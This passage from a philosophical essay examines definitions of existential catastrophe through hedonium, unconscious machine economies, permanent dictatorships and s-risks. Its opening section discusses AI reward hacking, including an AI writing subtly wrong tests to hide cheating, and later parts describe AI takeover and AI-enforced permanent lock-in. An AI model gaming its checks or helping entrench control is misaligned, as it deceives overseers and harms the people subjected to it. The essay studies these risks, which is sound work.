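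This evidence is about concepts, and the author concedes that it doesn't settle what goals an AI will have. Some readers doubted even the part about concepts. One pointed out that a key study of similar representations used models far smaller than the leading ones. Another noted that slight changes to a picture can still make a vision model misidentify it, so its concepts overlap with ours only in part. A third cited a statement by the AI company xAI that its Grok 4 model used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text. The author agreed that a growing share of reinforcement learning makes AIs less likely to end up alike.

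The longest exchange was about whether it helps that an AI understands what people mean. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence might understand what its programmers meant but pursue what they wrote instead. The author replied that AI now develops good representations of ideas like happiness long before it is too powerful to correct, so developers could in principle use them to specify its goal. Critics answered that nobody can extract the exact concept from a model or train another model to pursue it. The author claimed only that the problem has gone from practically impossible to "merely tricky". That is real progress on one obstacle, but a model with a good representation of happiness may still not aim to make anyone happy.

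The author's other reason for optimism is *reward hacking*, in which an AI collects its reward without doing the task. An agent that cheats on every small step can't complete a long project, so developers may have to solve the problem before they can build a capable general agent. A reader asked why developers couldn't patch one trick after another until the AI was clever enough to hide its cheating. The author answered that no set of patches would catch an AI that wrote subtly wrong tests for its own software, and that checking all its work by hand would defeat the purpose of using it. But an agent becomes worth using once its cheating is rare or hard to notice, so the commercial pressure might end well before developers find a real solution.

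One argument for squiggles doesn't depend on how developers train AI. As a mind becomes more capable, it tends to compress its knowledge into fewer, more general concepts. If it compresses its goals in the same way, they may shrink to some simple low-level pattern, and it may then fill space with that pattern. Someone who discussed this argument concluded instead that a mind that thought in such abstract terms might care about mathematical structures and the behaviour of algorithms rather than the arrangement of matter. It would then want computers everywhere instead of squiggles.

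## Minds without variety and complexity without minds

When a paperclip machine finishes its work, both observers and complex computation are gone. In two other imagined futures, only one of them disappears. In the first, all available matter feels intense pleasure and does nothing else, so there are observers but no complex computation. In the second, which Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children", an economy far more intricate than ours keeps running, but nobody in it feels anything.

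### Matter arranged for pleasure

Carl Shulman named the blissful matter *hedonium* in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. If computer programs can have experiences, designers could strip one down to the features that produce the most pleasure on very advanced hardware. Hedonium is hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and *dolorium* is hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy. LessWrong describes hedonium as a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of bliss.

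Such a universe would be extremely simple. A program presumably has to run to feel anything, so each unit would repeat the same short cycle forever. Suppose the design of one unit takes a billion bits to describe, and there are 10⁴⁰ copies in a regular grid. A description of the whole universe would be hardly longer than a description of one unit, because it would add only the number of copies, which takes about 133 bits, and a short instruction about the grid.

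The simple-state definition therefore applies to hedonium. The termination definition doesn't apply if observers are beings with experiences, because the universe is full of them. But if an observer is something that gathers and uses information, hedonium probably contains none, since a program that repeats one cycle has no new information to gather. No complex computation is left either, so both definitions apply in that sense of "observer". From here on, "observer" means a being with experiences unless otherwise noted.

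Both definitions also treat hedonium and dolorium alike. To a classical utilitarian, who judges a future by its total pleasure minus its total pain, futures filled with them could be the best and the worst that physics allows. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* points out that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach, including people and animals, into uniform bliss. It suggests that they may be a greater threat to intelligent life than negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Classical utilitarians would still have reason to convert matter after suffering had been abolished, when negative utilitarians could stop.

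Existing definitions of existential catastrophe handle hedonium awkwardly. If an AI turned humanity into hedonium next year, intelligent life would go extinct prematurely, so this would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition however happy the hedonium was. It would also count under the best extinction-based definition that Greaves finds, which refers to life that is both intelligent and sentient. Yet she explains in a footnote that the underlying aim is for large numbers of beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future, which hedonium would achieve better than almost anything else.

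### How many experiences there are

The utilitarian total counts every unit of hedonium separately, but it isn't obvious that identical minds have separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or together produce only one. He calls the first view *duplication* and the second *unification*.

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, supports Unification with a thought experiment. You and an exact duplicate lie unconscious in a room while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. No single swap seems to move you to the other side of the room, yet by the end you and your duplicate have in effect changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there can be two streams of experience throughout, one on each side, however many persons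 we count.

Bostrom gives several reasons to prefer Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so nobody could object to the copying on those grounds. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already, and under Unification nobody could cause any new pleasure or pain.

His other argument is that counting identical experiences as one would stop measurements from being evidence. Measurements put the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 through error, but far more will read 2.7, and this difference in frequency is why the reading is evidence. If all identical experiences counted as one, the difference would vanish. This seems a better argument than the one about pain, because a moral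 conclusion can be unwelcome and still be true, whereas losing measurements as evidence would undermine our reasons for believing anything about the universe.

If Unification is true after all, 10⁴⁰ identical units of hedonium contain one experience between them, and running the cycle again adds nothing. A utilitarian would regard this future as almost empty. But giving each unit a tiny distinguishing feature, such as a slightly different background sensation, would bring back the 10⁴⁰ experiences. The feature would need only 133 bits, and the universe would still have a short description, because "one unit for each number up to 10⁴⁰" covers them all.

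Duplication also has strange consequences. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program. Someone splits every part lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation, making two computers that run the same program. By Duplication, there are now two experiences, although the current and the amount of copper haven't changed. Bostrom thinks the insulation makes the difference because only with it could the two halves respond differently to different inputs. So a hedonium builder could double the pleasure by splitting the wires this way, and double it again by splitting the halves. Bostrom also argues that the number of identical experiences is a fraction in some cases with unreliable components.

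### What another copy is worth

Even if a million identical minds have a million experiences, they might not be worth a million times as much as one. A participant in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* separates the number of experiences from their total value, and most objections to hedonium are about the value.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but nearly every standard theory implies that Homogeneity is.

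Three different lives might have welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. Raising the first two to 10, while leaving the lives as different as before, helps two people and harms nobody, so it looks like an improvement. Three copies of the best life would also have levels of 10, 10 and 10. If only welfare levels matter, the copies are as good as the improved lives, and therefore better than the original lives. On the Saturation View, raising the first two lives to 10 is an improvement, but welfare levels are not all that matters.

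The theory places every experience on a map of possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place and the places near it, and a world's value is the total brightness of its map. The brightness at each place levels off, so further experiences of the same kind add less and less.

The draft's toy version has a map of nine squares in a three-by-three grid. An experience from the middle of an edge spreads its welfare equally over its own square and the five squares that touch it. A square that receives a total of *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. Suppose we have 48 units of welfare to create:

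- If they all go to one kind of experience on an edge, six squares receive 8 each, and the world is worth 6 × 8/9, or about 5.3.
- If they are split equally between the four kinds in the middles of the edges, the corners receive 4 each, the edges 6 and the centre 8. The world is worth about 7.5.

Doubling the welfare of the uniform world raises its value only to about 5.6, and no amount of welfare could raise it to 6. The full theory has an enormous number of kinds, and the value of copies falls much more slowly. MacAskill explains in *The Saturation View*, a later post of replies to comments, that two "bliss-clones" are still a lot better than one. He tried to base the theory on Unification but found that it led to a universe of lives with only trivial differences, like the numbered units of hedonium.

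MacAskill's main argument for valuing variety starts with a single life. If you could live for an extremely long time, you would probably choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if you were guaranteed never to feel bored. He suggests that the same should hold across lives, since utilitarians already deny that the boundaries between people have deep moral importance. He also observes that the first version of Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than the thousandth replica.

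The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety between lives. *The reified referent* develops the objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second eats a wonderful meal, while in the other world both eat the meal. If all these experiences are equally good, neither person has a reason to prefer one world to the other, so the post concludes that the varied world could be better only from the viewpoint of an imaginary spectator.

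MacAskill answers that some people also value art or wild places even when no one benefits from them. That is true, but a utilitarian who likes hedonium won't share those values either. *The reified referent* also faces a difficulty, because nobody experiences a world's total welfare, just as nobody experiences its variety. The post replies that a total at least adds up things that people feel. The post also asks why anyone should prefer two isolated people at a welfare level of 6 to one at 2 and one at 10, and its principle seems unable to supply a reason.

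The Saturation View also faces a version of Bostrom's problem about infinity. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already be saturated, so that nothing we do adds any value. Forethought admits that this may well be our situation, and leans towards letting further experiences add an infinitely small amount of value, which would at least break ties.

If the view is right, hedonium would destroy most of the future's value and so be an existential catastrophe. But MacAskill accepts that, on this view, even a future of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were broadly human, because a vast range of other possible lives would never exist. Someone who defines existential catastrophe by the share of value lost might then have to count that future as one too. The simple-state definition avoids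 this result because it counts a future as a catastrophe only if it is simple.

One of MacAskill's readers suggests a different reason why hedonium would be bad. Perhaps people need relationships with others who differ from them, so an isolated blissful mind isn't as well off as it feels. The best thing to copy would then be a whole community, or an improved Earth. The reader finds a universe of identical Earths much less troubling than hedonium, and most people would probably agree. But a full description of that universe would be barely longer than a description of one Earth. To distinguish it from hedonium, the simple-state definition would have to include how complex each part is as well as how much the parts differ.

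### Pleasure without contact with reality

Besides variety, hedonium lacks achievement and contact with reality. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, tried to show that these matter apart from how life feels. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You might feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, you would plug in for the rest of your life and forget that you had done so.

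Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to a *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"*, he gave three reasons: we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we don't want to be confined to a man-made reality. He was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a person's life better or worse for them.

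The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another did not want to plug into the machine. The fact that most people value reality doesn't prove that reality is valuable, so the article treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which reality being valuable would explain why so many people care about it.

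The refusals may have other explanations. In the study with the 84% figure, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The remaining refusers still made up about 55% of all participants, compared with at most 16% who were willing. People may also prefer the life they already have. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) reports on a reversed version in which participants learn that they are already in a simulation and may leave it. De Brigard thinks the responses support an explanation based on biases, including a preference for the status quo.

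This matters for hedonium because only some of it would replace existing lives. If the Earth were turned into hedonium, billions of people would lose everything they have, and a preference for the status quo might explain part of our horror. But turning a lifeless galaxy into hedonium would take nothing from anyone. If we still think that people with real projects and friendships would be a better use of the galaxy, attachment to our own lives can't be the whole explanation.

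If everyone in the universe lived in an experience machine, their experiences could be as varied as ours, and producing them would take a great deal of complex computation. This future would not be an existential catastrophe under either the termination definition or the simple-state definition, although anyone who shares Nozick's view would think something very important was missing.

### An economy with no one in it

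In Bostrom's Disneyland, machines design products, trade with each other and make scientific discoveries, but none of them is conscious and nobody else is left. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that he expects many possible futures to end up this way. He imagines an economy in which superintelligent competitors are as productive as possible and have no spare resources. If consciousness uses resources and doesn't increase output, firms without it will outcompete the rest.

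Such a future could come about without anyone choosing it. People might gradually replace themselves with machines they believed to be conscious, and the machines might keep talking about their feelings because they had learned to talk from people. The last conscious observer might then disappear without anyone noticing.

Disneyland has lost its observers but has more complex computation than ever, so the termination definition doesn't apply. We could change the definition to require something else, but each version gives a different pair of answers:

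| A catastrophe is the end of… | Hedonium | Disneyland |
|---|---|---|
| observers and complex computation | No | No |
| observers | No | Yes |
| complex computation | Yes | No |
| observers or complex computation | Yes | Yes |

The choice between these versions depends on what one values. A classical utilitarian would choose the end of observers, and someone who values only complexity would choose the end of complex computation. Someone who thinks a good future needs both observers and complexity would choose the last version. Neither definition in its original form covers Disneyland, which many people would consider no better than extinction.

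If an observer only has to gather and use information, Disneyland is full of observers and no version of the termination definition applies to it. That seems a good reason not to use this sense of "observer" when deciding whether a future is worth having.

The Disneyland scenario might also be temporary. Greaves remarks that a takeover by non-sentient AI needn't be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity dies out, as long as the AI later creates many beings with good lives. Even a small chance of this in every million years would add up over billions of years, as would a ruined civilisation's small chance of recovery. But the machines would need some reason to create such beings, and might instead create beings who suffered. A lifeless universe of paperclips has no comparable chance of producing good lives, so two futures without observers can differ greatly in expected value.

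### Complexity as the thing that matters

Someone could deny that Disneyland is a catastrophe. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, propose that organized complexity is valuable in itself, whether or not anyone enjoys it. They want an ethics that robots and extraterrestrials could also accept. They measure organized complexity by logical depth, the running time of the shortest program that produces an object. They derive three imperatives: preserve organized complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either.

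The proposal fits some common judgements. We think it is worse to destroy the last copy of a book than one of a hundred, and worse to lose a member of an endangered species than a member of an abundant one. Someone who prefers reading airport novels might still save the last copy of a Nobel Prize winner's novel over the last copy of an airport novel.

How much hedonium is worth under the theory depends on how one adds up complexity. Vidal and Delahaye describe several possible goals and don't choose between them. If the goal is to maximise the depth of the universe as a whole, two identical books are worth about as much as one, so 10⁴⁰ units of hedonium are worth about as much as a single unit. If the goal is to maximise the sum of the depths of all the parts, they are worth 10⁴⁰ times as much as one unit. The best plan under the additive goal would then be to find whatever object has the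 most depth for a given amount of matter and copy it everywhere. Classical utilitarianism leads to the same monoculture, with pleasure in place of depth.

A single unit of hedonium might even be quite deep. If a short program could find the best design, but only by searching through a huge number of alternatives, the design would have a short description and take a long time to compute. Dolorium could be equally deep for the same reason, which is a more serious problem. Vidal and Delahaye argue that hurting people is wrong because it damages their structural richness. They think happiness is worth promoting but is not the foundation of ethics. So it is hard to see how the theory could object to suffering that left everyone's structure intact.

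Disneyland has very high value under this theory because it is full of deep structures and keeps producing more. Killing people to build it would violate the imperative to preserve, because every human being is an extremely complex structure. But Vidal and Delahaye allow that preserving a structure's function can be enough, and they note that nobody misses computers with vacuum tubes. If unconscious machines did everything people do, it isn't clear what would have been lost under the theory.

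One of their own examples suggests that depth can't be all that matters. They describe the record of Bitcoin transactions as very deep, since it takes an enormous amount of computation to produce. A galaxy of computers that did nothing but lengthen such a record would keep getting deeper, but if there were nobody to use the record, it is hard to see why this would be better than a galaxy of paperclips.

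A weaker, more defensible claim is that complex things may be worth preserving for observers who could appear later. If the machines in Disneyland eventually created conscious beings, as Greaves allows, those beings would be much better off with libraries and working hospitals than in a universe of noise.

### Whether complex processing feels like anything

Disneyland is possible only if complex processing can occur without experience, as it certainly can on a small scale. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it remain conscious. The amount of processing therefore seems to matter less for consciousness than how a system organises it, but researchers disagree about which kind of organisation is needed.

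According to global workspace theory, we experience information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A machine that worked this way would presumably have experiences too, and a complex economy might contain many such machines. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, whatever the system computes. On this theory, an ordinary computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and feel almost nothing, so Disneyland would be possible. A large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have rich experience, which would make something like hedonium possible too.

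Supporters of these theories jointly designed experiments to test them against each other. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of both. Such experiments rely on people who can say what they experienced, and researchers have not agreed on how to extend the results to a machine built on different principles. A machine's statements about itself would be weak evidence, since it could have learned to describe feelings from human descriptions.

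Philosophers also disagree about whether any amount of research on how systems work could answer the question. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* defends a form of *illusionism*, which denies that consciousness is something immaterial that no functional description can capture. On this view, pain really hurts, but it is a certain state of the brain. Finding out how to build hedonium would then take a great deal of detailed research, but the whole answer would be knowable in principle.

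Opponents often appeal to *philosophical zombies*, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but feel nothing. If zombies are possible, a complete account of how a machine works doesn't logically settle whether it has experiences. A law of nature could still connect the two, so someone can believe zombies are possible and also expect every sufficiently humanlike machine to be conscious.

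It is equally uncertain how simple a conscious system can be. Bostrom assumes that a single logic gate is far too simple and that experience requires many basic operations. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the smallest unit of hedonium would have to be. The builders would have a strong incentive to make each unit as small as possible so that they could make more of them. If they relied on a mistaken theory and removed a feature that experience requires, they would fill the universe with repeating programs that felt nothing, and both definitions of catastrophe would apply.

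## A permanent dictatorship

A permanent dictatorship could ruin the future even if it kept the complexity that hedonium lacks and the observers that Disneyland lacks. Suppose that one regime controls the whole Earth and nobody can overthrow it. Billions of people go on working, raising children and writing computer programs, and the regime runs a vast amount of computation just to watch them. Neither the termination definition nor the simple-state definition applies to this world. Yet it is a standard example of an existential catastrophe, because humanity has lost most of what it could have achieved.

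### How a regime could last

Every past dictatorship depended on people, who grow old, quarrel and change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime would find it much easier to keep AI systems loyal forever than human supporters. A world government would also have no foreign rivals to defeat it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term *lock-in* for a civilisation's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or into conditions that lead to such a state. An advanced AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and reload the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. Someone who seized power for ten years could use that time to find ways to keep it for another twenty, and by then such an AI might exist. Lock-in doesn't require a single ruler, because if star systems are easy to defend,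 the first settlers of each one may keep it indefinitely under their own regime.

Rulers have also needed their subjects' work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need has always given ordinary people some influence, and has eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to represent its citizens. If they are right, the end of every past tyranny is weaker evidence than it seems that future ones will end.

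A reader's reply under *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, gives two reasons to doubt that even an AI could rule forever. Rational agents sometimes choose at random, so an AI dictator might one day open a way out by chance. New evidence might also gradually change what the concepts in its goals mean. Small chances like these add up over time. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, a regime would need a yearly chance of collapse of no more than about one in ten billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that an institution was that stable. A realistic "permanent" dictatorship would therefore still have a slight chance of ending.

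### When the catastrophe happens

In Example A, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies.

A definition based on extinction dates the catastrophe to the eruption. The termination definition dates it no earlier, and would date it later if any surviving animals count as observers. But the takeover did most of the harm, because it made humanity's eventual extinction inevitable. Bostrom's definition gives the better answer here because it dates the catastrophe to the takeover, which permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

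In Example B, a similar regime takes over but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's wording doesn't settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. If it isn't, the definition leaves out something we have the same reasons to prevent. If it is, and humanity later escapes, a supposedly permanent loss turns out to be temporary.

Their solution is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves makes this more precise by defining the value of humanity's future as whatever the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A "large fraction" of that value might be 90%, though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

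Suppose that the future is worth 100 before the takeover and that extinction is worth 0. If the regime lasts, the future is worth 2, but there is a 1% chance of escaping and regaining the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98.

The takeover has cost 97.02 of the original 100, so it is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 90%.

If the chance of escape is *p*, the expected value is 2 + 98*p*. The takeover passes the 90% threshold only if *p* is below about 8%, but it passes a 50% threshold if *p* is below about 49%. Two people could therefore agree that a regime had a 20% chance of ending, and agree about what life under it was worth, but disagree about whether its arrival was an existential catastrophe because they used different thresholds.

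Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two catastrophes if the chance of escape disappears some time after the takeover, because each event removes most of the expected value that was left. Whether the second event does so depends on how bad the regime is. In the example, losing the chance of escape reduces the expected value by only about a third, from 2.98 to 2. The loss would pass the 90% threshold only if life under the regime were worth less than about 0.11.

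Oddly, the supervolcano does count as an existential catastrophe under a definition based on fractions, because reducing the value from 2 to 0 destroys everything that remained. The takeover, which destroyed the first 98 points, counts too. To say that the takeover was much worse, we have to compare the amounts lost.

If humanity does escape, the expected value rises from 2.98 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an *existential eucatastrophe*, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better, and suggest the origin of life as an earlier example. The takeover then still counts as a catastrophe, even though the loss wasn't permanent, and the escape counts as a eucatastrophe.

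The alternative, which Greaves also considers, is to judge events by how much value is actually lost. A takeover with a 1% chance of escape is then 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe, and only later generations can find out whether it was one. This approach can also count a good deed as an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people might become a permanent dictator. Greaves finds this a little odd but mostly harmless, since nobody could have predicted the result and nobody should spend money on preventing such deeds.

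### Learning that a regime is permanent

In a case that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within people's lifetimes. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and discovering the truth would be terrible news but not itself a catastrophe.

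Whether a definition agrees depends on how it handles probabilities. Greaves prefers *evidential* probabilities, meaning those that someone's evidence supports. Suppose the public's evidence gives a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 2. Otherwise it is worth 100. The expected value is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2 = 90.2. Suppose also that convincing evidence of lock-in would raise the 10% to 99%. There are two ways to calculate what the discovery does:

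- *Conditioning* treats the discovery as news. The expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, a loss of about 97%, so the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe.
- *Imaging* asks what would be true if the discovery happened, and holds fixed everything that the discovery doesn't cause. Finding out about a lock-in doesn't create one, so the chance of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90.2.

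Imaging gives the intuitive answer, but it involves supposing that the evidence would probably be misleading. The same distinction separates evidential from causal decision theory, which led to different conclusions about whether Margaret should run her simulations. Greaves doesn't think the other answer would do much harm. People who wanted to avoid this "catastrophe" could make the bad news less likely only by also making good news less likely, so they would have no reason to spend anything on avoiding it.

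Under imaging, whether an event is a catastrophe also depends on how we describe it. The same takeover can be described as "a dictatorship takes over" or "a permanent dictatorship takes over". If the future was worth 100 beforehand, the first description leaves an expected value of 90.2, which isn't a catastrophe, and the second leaves 2, which is.

Catastrophes that everyone already knows about raise a different difficulty. If a permanent regime took over in 2010, people's evidence in 2023 includes that fact, so imaging on it does not change their probabilities. Greaves replies that we should use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

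Objective chances would avoid this, because the chance of escape can fall whether or not anyone knows. But if the laws of physics are deterministic at the smallest scale, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along, and no event ever lowers the expected value of the future. We would then need chances from some higher-level theory, like the one behind President Kennedy's estimate that the risk of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". There are many such theories, from biology to social science, and no obvious way to choose between them, so Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, though she thinks a reasonable person could prefer objective chances.

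### What "potential" means

Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential and doesn't mention probabilities, but Greaves argues that defining potential brings them back in. Her test case is Example B with a probability added, a *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch* that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling.

One could define humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. In the worked example, that value is 100 both before and after the takeover, because escape remains possible. By this definition, the takeover destroys no potential. One might want to count only realistic possibilities, but the natural way to decide which ones are realistic is by how probable they are.

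Potential could also mean the value we would expect if humanity acted as well as it could. This definition fails for dictatorships in particular, because if everyone followed the best possible policy, the dictators would resign. The regime is a catastrophe because they won't resign, which this definition leaves out.

The remaining option is to identify potential with expected value, and Greaves concludes that we may as well just say "expected value". She doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive. Someone could insist on a moral difference between people who can't overthrow a regime and people who could but almost certainly won't. That difference might affect whom we blame, but if the possible outcomes have the same probabilities and values in both cases, it is hard to see why it should affect how much the world has lost.

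### Worse than extinction

A dictatorship could also be much worse than extinction. The next table gives one that tortures most people forever an arbitrary value of −500, on the same scale as before.

| Outcome | Expected value | Share of the original 100 lost | Which of the two definitions applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strict halt | 0 | 100% | Termination |
| A lifeless, dull state forever | 0 | 100% | Both |
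| A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | 2.98 | 97.02% | Neither |
| A dictatorship with no escape | 2 | 98% | Neither |
| A dictatorship that tortures most people forever | −500 | 600% | Neither |

The halt and the dull state are equal only because we set the dull state at zero, which the theorem about AIXI also required. The worst outcome by far is one that both definitions miss, because its victims are observers and the society that torments them may be very complex.

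The expected-value definition counts all five as existential catastrophes at a threshold of 90%, but that label doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a policy replaces a 10% chance of extinction with a 2% chance of a future worth −1,000. The policy makes existential catastrophe a fifth as likely, but it lowers the expected value from 90 to 78. Anyone who thinks that some futures are worse than none can't rely on the probability of existential catastrophe alone.

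There may be no limit to how bad a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an "Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making this society ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, whereas a wonderful society doesn't seem to become ten times better when it grows by the same factor. If there is a fairly low limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, a tiny chance of the worst futures can outweigh everything else. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. By the paper's estimate, humanity's survival could then be bad in expectation if the chance that someone would use all of them to produce suffering were more than about one in 10²².

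Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an *s-risk*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats s-risks as a special class of existential risks, but MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, had already called this view a mistake. If a quarter of a future universe is full of suffering and the rest is full of happiness, and the two cancel one for one, that future is worth half as much as a completely happy one. It therefore isn't an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 90% lost value. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the same future is worth nothing, so it is an existential catastrophe. On a sufficiently suffering-focused theory, any future that doesn't nearly eliminate suffering might be one.

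An older definition of s-risk required suffering far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. A comment under MichaelA's post notes that a galaxy-wide utopia where people still had occasional headaches would meet this definition. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, now asks whether the suffering is significant compared with what we should otherwise expect.

Greaves's measure has trouble with futures whose expected value is below that of extinction. Some people think humanity's future is like this, for example because of what humans do to other animals. If they put its value at −50, an event counts as an existential catastrophe when it causes a loss greater than 90% of −50, or −45. An event that makes no difference therefore counts, because its loss of 0 is greater than −45. So does an event that improves the future by 40 points. Greaves acknowledges that her approach assumes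 extinction would be enormously bad and that people who reject this need another benchmark, but one purpose of the concept was to let people with different values discuss the same events.

Greaves also describes a case of *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. A sadist creates more people this century than we should expect to live after the year 2200, and all of them are tortured throughout their lives. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. If the torture is worth −100 and the later future is worth 100, the total is 0, the same as for extinction. Yet her preferred definition excludes the case, because it requires the loss to be permanent. She adds this condition to focus attention on the dangers people worry about, which nearly all involve lasting losses. That is a sensible reason for a working definition, but it means that an event can be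 as bad as extinction without being an existential catastrophe.

### Regimes with the same description

A permanent dictatorship is also a good test of whether we can define existential catastrophe without mentioning value. We can describe lock-in neutrally, as a state that a civilisation will almost certainly never leave. But *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a permanent dictator might want to maximise the good, maximise the bad or do anything in between. Two regimes could have the same surveillance, constitution and chance of collapse, yet one could be worth 2 and the other 95. Under a definition that mentions only surveillance, control and permanence, either both would count as catastrophes or neither would.

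The subjects' opinions also aren't a reliable guide to whether a catastrophe has happened. MichaelA discusses Ord's idea of a *desired dystopia*, in which many people support the arrangement that ruins their future. They might lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or forever overlook some serious injustice, and perhaps none of them would ever consider it a catastrophe.

A purely descriptive definition could still be useful if it kept disputes about values out of scientific work. *Democratising Risk* proposes separating the two. Some researchers would study how global catastrophes and extinction could happen, while others would study how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are good or bad. For the second task, it suggests starting with a list of dystopias that most theories of value reject. It also objects that existing definitions don't specify how severe a loss must be or how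 likely it must be to last. That objection is fair, as the gap between the 50% and 90% thresholds showed.

Greaves thinks scientists can manage without a purely descriptive definition. They can leave the general concept evaluative and use neutral terms to study particular events it seems to cover, such as AI-enabled lock-in. In practice, this is close to what *Democratising Risk* recommends.

She does see a use for more descriptive definitions, in which someone replaces the evaluative part with a description of the cases they believe matter most. Such a definition is narrower and easier to apply, but it depends on that person's beliefs about which cases matter. The termination and simple-state definitions both look like this kind. Each describes a future that nearly everyone would consider worthless, and each leaves out the dictatorship because its description includes nothing that a dictatorship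 destroys.

Under the alternative definition, whether stagnation is an existential catastrophe depends on what "value" means. *Democratising Risk* objects that Bostrom's account puts a billion years of equitable, sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. A population of ten billion lasting a billion years would have 10¹⁹ years of life in total, which is one part in 10¹⁵ of the 10³⁴ that Bostrom estimates for a civilisation spread across space. Someone who adds up years of life would therefore consider this world almost as great a loss as extinction, while someone who values equality and a stable environment might consider it close to ideal.

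Readers of Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a similar disagreement in a forum discussion. One doubted that losing a small chance of settling the galaxy would be a catastrophe, even if most expected value depended on that chance. Another answered that the concept is meant for exactly this kind of loss, even if billions of people go on to have good lives. The second reader also disliked the new definition because it depends entirely on the word "value", which they found opaque.

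Any threshold also leaves out the losses that fall below it. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk but lock in more authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% worse. On the scale used above, the future is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. Yet under Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, we should choose the government. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes paying attention to every *grand challenge*, meaning an issue on which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

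How often this matters depends on how bad lock-ins usually are. A reply under *Against Maxipok* suggests that most harmful lock-ins would leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. This might be true of brutal dictatorships, but it seems less likely for a government that is only somewhat too powerful.

### A family of endpoints

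Recent work on AI risk mostly uses Ord's definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses existential catastrophe to separate permanent loss of control over AI from less absolute forms. Example B is hard to classify this way too, because a loss of control with a 1% chance of recovery is neither clearly permanent nor clearly reversible.

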